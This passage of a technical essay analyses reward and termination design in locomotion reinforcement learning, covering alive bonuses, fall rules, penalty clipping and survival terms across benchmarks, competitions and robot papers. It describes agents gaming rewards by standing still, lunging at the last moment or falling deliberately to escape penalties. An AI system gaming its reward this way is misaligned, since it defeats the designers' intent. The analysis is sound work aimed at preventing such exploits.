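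Model-based algorithms often avoid having to learn the fall rule by copying the true one into the model. The published code for MBPO, a well-known algorithm from 2019, contains hand-written fall rules for tasks such as Hopper and Walker2d. Hopper's rule is easy to copy because the observation includes the torso's height and angle, so a program can check the exact limits on every predicted state.

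The copied termination rule gives the model-based algorithm information that a model-free competitor, such as SAC, has to learn from its own falls, so it could make the model-based algorithm look more efficient than it is. The size of this benefit is unknown and could be small, because a model-free agent falls often early in training and gets a clear signal each time. Comparing the same model-based algorithm with the copied rule and with a learned one would measure the benefit. HalfCheetah is unaffected because its episodes never end early.

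### A suite without a fall rule

The DeepMind Control Suite, another popular set of MuJoCo tasks, avoids many of these problems because its episodes don't end when the body falls. In a proposal to the developers of MuJoCo Playground, a newer collection that includes versions of these tasks, Yann lists how the suite's walking task differs from the Gym-style Walker2d in Brax:

| | Gym-style Walker2d | Control Suite walker |
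|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | Nearly fixed and upright | Any body angle, joints anywhere in their range |
| Reward | Speed plus alive bonus minus control cost | Standing score multiplied by walking score |
| After a fall | Episode ends | Episode continues |

Multiplying the scores makes standing worth much less than in Gym. In the suite's code, each step's reward is at most 1, and the speed factor for the walker and the humanoid is one sixth when the body isn't moving. Standing still for 1,000 steps therefore earns at most about 167 out of 1,000, compared with 5,000 out of 7,500 in the Gym Humanoid example.

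The suite also sets target speeds. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, a reimplementation, lists them as 1 for walking and 10 for running, with a standing height of 1.4. Moving faster than the target earns nothing extra, so a score near 1,000 is close to the maximum, whereas nobody knows the highest possible score in Gym's Humanoid.

In the Control Suite, as in HalfCheetah, agents have no reason to fall on purpose, but mistakes in handling truncation affect every episode. The suite also tests a different skill, because a walker that can start in any position has to learn to get up. Much of its early data is collected on the ground, and Peng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found in their experiments that this made learning harder. An algorithm that ranks higher in Gym than in the Control Suite may depend more on Gym's rule of ending episodes at a fall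 to filter its data.

Users can switch between the two kinds of task without noticing. According to Yann, Brax now directs users to MuJoCo Playground as a replacement for its own tasks, but Playground's walker and hopper follow the Control Suite's rules. Yann needed the original Walker2d for a safe reinforcement learning project and had to rebuild its starting pose, reward and fall rule on top of Playground's version.

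## Reports from competitions and robot training

Outside the standard benchmarks, much of the evidence about alive bonuses and fall rules comes from forum posts, bug reports and remarks in robotics papers. These reports can show that a behaviour occurs under particular rules, but not how often, because people write about the agents that surprise them and rarely about the ones that walk as intended. They usually can't isolate a cause either, since few people repeat the training with only one rule changed.

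### Points for standing in Learn to Move

The Learn to Move competition asked entrants to make a simulated human body with 22 muscles walk, following a field of target velocities. In the forum post *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, an entrant listed 22 fixed muscle commands that earned about 60 points, depending on the starting position. The commands are the same at every time step, so the controller can't react when the body starts to tip.

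The entrant found the numbers in about an hour without a learning algorithm. They set every muscle to 0.1, varied the values while watching the simulation, and found a posture that stayed up a little longer than usual and earned about 10 points. Changing one number, used for both legs, from 0.8 to 0.886927 raised the score to about 60. A learning algorithm could also reach a standing posture by making small adjustments that raise the score, whereas walking requires muscle commands that change in a coordinated rhythm. The post shows that standing was easy to find and earned points, but it doesn't show that learning algorithms settled on this posture, because a person found it.

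In the GitHub post *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, luckeciano warned that agents could score well without walking. The positive rewards came from an alive bonus and footstep duration, so an agent could step on the spot or stretch one footstep over the whole episode. In one test, an agent earned 47 points with a single footstep and lost only about 10 for effort and deviating from the target velocity.

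luckeciano's original argument wrongly assumed that the target velocity was zero at the starting position, so that standing there would have incurred no penalty. luckeciano withdrew this claim after another user asked about it. The objection still holds, because the loss of about 10 points already includes the velocity penalty. The footstep reward also worked like a second alive bonus, so removing the official one would not have solved the problem. Neither entrant reported how many submissions stood still.

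### A humanoid that slid on its hips

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. In one, Batra and colleagues removed the height limit that normally ends a humanoid's walking episode. The agent fell over immediately and used its hips to push itself along the ground, with its torso and hands in the air.

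Batra and colleagues wanted many different gaits, not just the fastest one. Their algorithm rewarded new behaviour and sorted gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that no gait could have a value near zero for both feet, but the algorithm found one that slid on the hips. An algorithm that only maximized the usual reward might never have tried this gait, or might have dropped it for one with a higher reward.

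The anecdote shows that the height limit had ruled out a workable way of moving, but not that humanoids usually slide without it. When Sun and colleagues turned off the fall rule, their humanoid never learned to move forward. If the two humanoids' bodies were similar enough, a humanoid can move along the ground, but an ordinary learning algorithm may not learn how.

The last-moment lunge has also turned up in robot training. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a legged robot mainly for being close to a target position at the end of the episode. The paper warns that a policy can learn to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation, the reset hides the consequences, but a real robot would crash. Extending the reward over a longer final period should discourage lunging, because the robot then has to stay near the target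 instead of just passing it in the air.

### When penalties outweigh rewards

That robot also receives penalties throughout the episode, and they are larger when it walks. Until it learns to reach the target, it could lose reward on most steps, and falling early would stop the losses. Such penalties are common in robot training because designers want to protect motors and joints and keep movements smooth.

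Penalties that grow as the robot approaches a fall can make the problem worse. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper about AI-written training code for robots, criticizes a humanoid fall rule written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The code applied a penalty of 3 per metre of height lost below 1.10 m, and a penalty of 2 for each body part other than the feet that touched something with a force above 1 N. The episode ended when the height fell below 0.85 m or such a contact exceeded 10 N.

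The paper criticizes the code for not clearly separating recoverable stumbles from falls. The penalty values create a further problem, because the agent gains by turning a stumble into a fall unless other rewards outweigh the penalties. A humanoid crouching at 0.90 m loses 0.6 per step, but it can end the episode and stop the loss by sinking a little more than 5 cm. If it presses a hand on the ground with 5 N, it loses 2 per step, but pressing with 11 N ends the episode.

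Training code can prevent this by clipping negative totals to zero, adding a survival term (an alive bonus) or penalizing falls. Suppose a robot should walk at 1 m/s, and its speed reward is exp(−error²/0.25), the formula that *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses to turn errors into rewards. The penalties in this table are invented, and the last column gives the fall penalty above which continuing forever is better than falling at once, at γ = 0.99.

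| Behaviour | Speed reward | Penalties | Total | Clipped total | Total with survival term of 2 | Fall penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth walking at 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.17 | none |
| Rough walking at 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Violent lurching at 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 2.00 | −1.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 163 |
| Standing still | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.01 | none |

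### What clipping hides

legged_gym, an open-source framework for training legged robots, can clip the total reward at zero through a setting called "only_positive_rewards". LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a framework based on legged_gym, lists this as on by default. With clipping, no step can earn less than the zero that follows termination, so falling on purpose never pays.

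But clipping also hides the difference between rough walking and violent lurching. Both earn zero in the example, so the robot gains nothing by cutting its penalties from 2.00 to 0.50. Adding another penalty, such as one for collisions, would not change what either earns. A designer who sees a lurching robot might double all the penalties, but smooth walking would then also fall below zero before clipping, and all three ways of moving would earn zero.

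Clipping negative rewards to zero can also change which gait is best. Suppose one gait earns 0.1 on every step, while another alternates between 0.5 and −0.9, averaging −0.2. After clipping, the second gait averages 0.25, which is higher than the first. The robot can concentrate its worst behaviour in a few steps, because once a step's total is below zero, further penalties don't reduce its clipped reward.

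A fall penalty can disappear in the same way if the program adds it to the total before clipping. The program has to add it after clipping for it to have its full effect.

The survival term in the table preserves all the differences between behaviours. However, a term of 2 per step is equivalent to a hidden fall penalty of 200 at γ = 0.99. With the term added, smooth walking earns only 8% more than standing still, so the robot has little to gain by risking a fall.

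An explicit fall penalty leaves the other rewards unchanged, but a penalty of 20 would stop only the rough walker, not the lurching one, from falling on purpose.

Multiplying reward terms is another way to keep the total from going negative. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival reward, which is 1 within the permitted range and 0 outside it, by an efficiency score between 0 and 1. Wasting energy lowers the reward but can't push it below zero. Unlike clipping, this still gives a very wasteful step a lower reward than a less wasteful one.

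### Survival terms and fall penalties in practice

Some survival terms are much larger than the rewards for the task. *HuMBLE*, which trains humanoids such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the Unitree G1, gives 30 per step for survival and at most 10 for following velocity commands. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, a robot that follows it perfectly earns 40 per step, before penalties such as those for torque and foot sliding. A robot that stands still earns about 35.1, because it gets the survival term, the full reward for not turning and a tiny part of the speed reward.

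At *HuMBLE*'s discount factor of 0.99, walking is better than standing only if the robot falls less than about once every 700 time steps, or 14 seconds. An untrained robot could hardly manage that. *HuMBLE*'s robots do learn to walk, probably because they already know how when they begin training on commands with this reward. They first learn to imitate human motion, with simulated forces that help hold them up.

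The paper also describes training a G1 without human motion data, again using a constant survival term but adjusting the term's size. The range of commanded speeds widened as the robot got better at following them. At low commanded speeds, a robot standing still is already close to the target speed, so it can learn to walk gradually.

Even *HuMBLE*'s survival term of 30 doesn't always keep the total reward positive, because the imitation reward subtracts squared errors, which have no upper limit. The paper scales each error by how much the recorded movement varies. If the G1's four scaled errors were equal, the total would become negative when each reached about 3.5, before counting the other penalties. The episode ends when the torso strays too far from the recording, which limits some of these errors.

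Other designs penalise the fall itself. *HuB* (2025), which trains humanoids to hold difficult balancing poses, uses a termination penalty of 60, compared with a weight of 160 for keeping the centre of mass over the supporting foot in one-legged poses. If the program scales all terms in the same way, a well-balanced robot that falls loses far more in missed rewards than from the penalty. The penalty also does little to discourage deliberate falling when the robot is doing badly, because mismatched foot contacts have a weight of −250 per step.

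The Isaac Gym Humanoid task combines both methods. Its reward code, reproduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), includes a reward for staying alive and a "death cost" for fallen agents. It also rewards the humanoid for keeping its torso upright and for facing the right way. A humanoid can collect all three rewards while standing still, so standing still can earn more than the alive reward alone.

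### Robots that halt in front of obstacles

*Light-Loco-Parkour* has no term called an alive bonus, but its reward weights show why its robots tended to halt before the hardest obstacles. A robot that is commanded to walk straight ahead but stands still gets 3.1 per step, made up of 2.0 for not turning and 1.1 for staying upright. Walking at the commanded speed raises the total to 5.1.

The remedy adds 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. A simplified calculation shows how this changes the risk worth taking. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each attempt at an obstacle takes 25 steps (half a second), after which the robot either falls or walks on safely forever. Ignoring the smaller penalties, halting is worth 310. The attempt is worth

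5.1 × 22.2 + s × 0.778 × 510

where s is the chance of success, 22.2 is the discounted number of steps in the attempt and 0.778 is 0.99²⁵. This exceeds 310 if s is above 50%. With the bonus, walking earns 6.6 per step and the required chance drops to 32%.

The bonus therefore makes attempts worthwhile earlier in training, although a robot that almost always falls would still do better to stop. Training also starts on easier terrain and moves robots to harder levels as they improve, which should raise their chances before they meet the worst obstacles. According to the paper, a robot trained with only the ordinary speed-tracking reward never crosses the hardest terrain. A common alternative is to reward the robot for approaching a position beyond the obstacle, but this robot cannot track its global position.

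The same problem came up when the robots learned to climb and vault. Imitating a recorded movement didn't get them across the obstacle reliably, so they were also rewarded for being close to a target beyond it, partly to keep them from stalling. The robots could perceive the obstacle, so this target didn't require a global position.

### Steering with termination rules

Termination rules can also exclude unwanted solutions one by one. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* ends the episode if the robot puts both feet on the board, twists more than 0.4 radians away from it, or lowers its trunk below 0.40 m. These rules block standing on the deck, riding sideways and crawling. The paper calls them "exploit-blocking terminations" but includes no experiments that remove them one at a time to test which ones matter.

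The rules work as deterrents because the robot earns reward for staying in position. The reward terms for an upright trunk, trunk height, stance and a low pushing foot add up to as much as 36 per second, even when the robot isn't moving. Moving forward added only about 15 at the average speeds the trained robots reached. A separate penalty of 10 discourages idling on the board.

The results of the three training runs suggest that staying in the episode mattered more than speed:

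| Run | Board speed (m/s) | Average episode (steps) | Average total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 480 | 306 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 583 | 352 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 433 | 281 | 0.65 |

The slowest run had the highest total reward. Its reward per step was slightly below the others', but its episodes lasted longer. One termination rule, which ends the episode when the board goes more than 1.4 m out, may have encouraged slow skating. The fastest run triggered it more than twice as often as the slowest. If the algorithm treats crossing the boundary as termination, a robot that skates faster loses its future rewards sooner. Treating it as truncation and bootstrapping, as *Light-Loco-Parkour* does when a robot leaves its patch of terrain, would remove that disincentive.

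A termination rule can define most of the task. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, the episode ends if the robot's centre of mass strays too far from a reference path, which is computed from a simple model of a mass on a springy leg. The reward contains only survival and efficiency, with no term for forward speed. The robot still has to move, because standing still would eventually take it out of the permitted range.

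Robots that learn to get up need a different termination rule, since ending the episode at a fall would leave them nothing to practise. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) ends an episode only after the robot has touched the ground for more than 10 seconds, and adds a penalty to keep robots from lying idle. At 50 steps per second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 10 seconds away is discounted to less than 1% of its full size. If the paper uses similar settings, the penalty gives a robot little incentive to move immediately after a fall, and that incentive has to come mostly from the rewards for raising its body.

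### Can an alive reward leave behaviour alone?

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* claims that its alive reward discourages early termination "without shaping behavior", but this is true only among equally safe gaits. The rat's reward formula allows a more specific test of the claim.

At each step, the rat gets 0.2 for being alive, up to 0.6 for being near the target speed and up to 0.2 more for matching it closely. The program adds up the rewards over an episode and divides by T, the "episode length". A training episode lasts at most 100 steps. The effect of the alive reward depends on whether T is always 100 or the number of steps the rat completed.

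Suppose the target is 1 m/s. One gait matches it exactly but falls after 50 steps. Another runs at 0.6 m/s and never falls, which earns 0.36 per step for speed. These are their scores (leaving out the missing alive reward on the step of the fall, which changes the score by at most 0.004):

| | Fast gait that falls | Slow gait that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| T = 100, no alive reward | 0.40 | 0.36 |
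| T = 100, alive reward | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| T = steps completed, no alive reward | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| T = steps completed, alive reward | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The claim fails whichever way T is defined. If T is always 100, the alive reward discourages the fall, but it also shapes behaviour by reversing the ranking of the two gaits. If T is the number of steps completed, the reward adds about 0.2 to both scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged but barely discourages falling.

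Dividing by the steps completed would also create an incentive to fall, which the alive reward does almost nothing to counter. A rat that ran perfectly for 50 steps and then stood still for 50 would average 0.60, while one that fell at step 50 would average about 1.00.

With T fixed at 100, the rat doesn't need an alive reward to prevent deliberate falling, because none of its rewards can be negative. Standing still when the target is 1 m/s earns it 0.2 of a possible 1, which is a much weaker incentive to stand still than in *HuMBLE*. *MIMIC-MJX* has a running task for a simulated rodent with a similar speed reward, a fall rule and no alive reward. Standing still in that task earns zero, the same as falling, so an alive reward would at least make standing better than falling.

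The rats learned to walk, trot and bound, so the alive reward evidently didn't prevent good gaits. But none of the paper's 19 training runs varied that reward, and the description is a design rationale, not an experimental result. In the *Learning to Locomote* experiment, different bonuses led to falling, walking or standing still, which is evidence against that rationale.

Some designers use an alive reward to change how a body moves. In *ALLSTEPS* (2020), a simulated humanoid crossing stepping stones tended to move unnaturally fast because it was rewarded for progress. The design therefore adds a reward for every step on which the humanoid keeps its root, the reference point of its body, at least 0.7 m above its lower foot. The episode ends if the root drops below that height. According to the paper, this reward helps the humanoid balance and keeps it from being "overly eager" to make progress.
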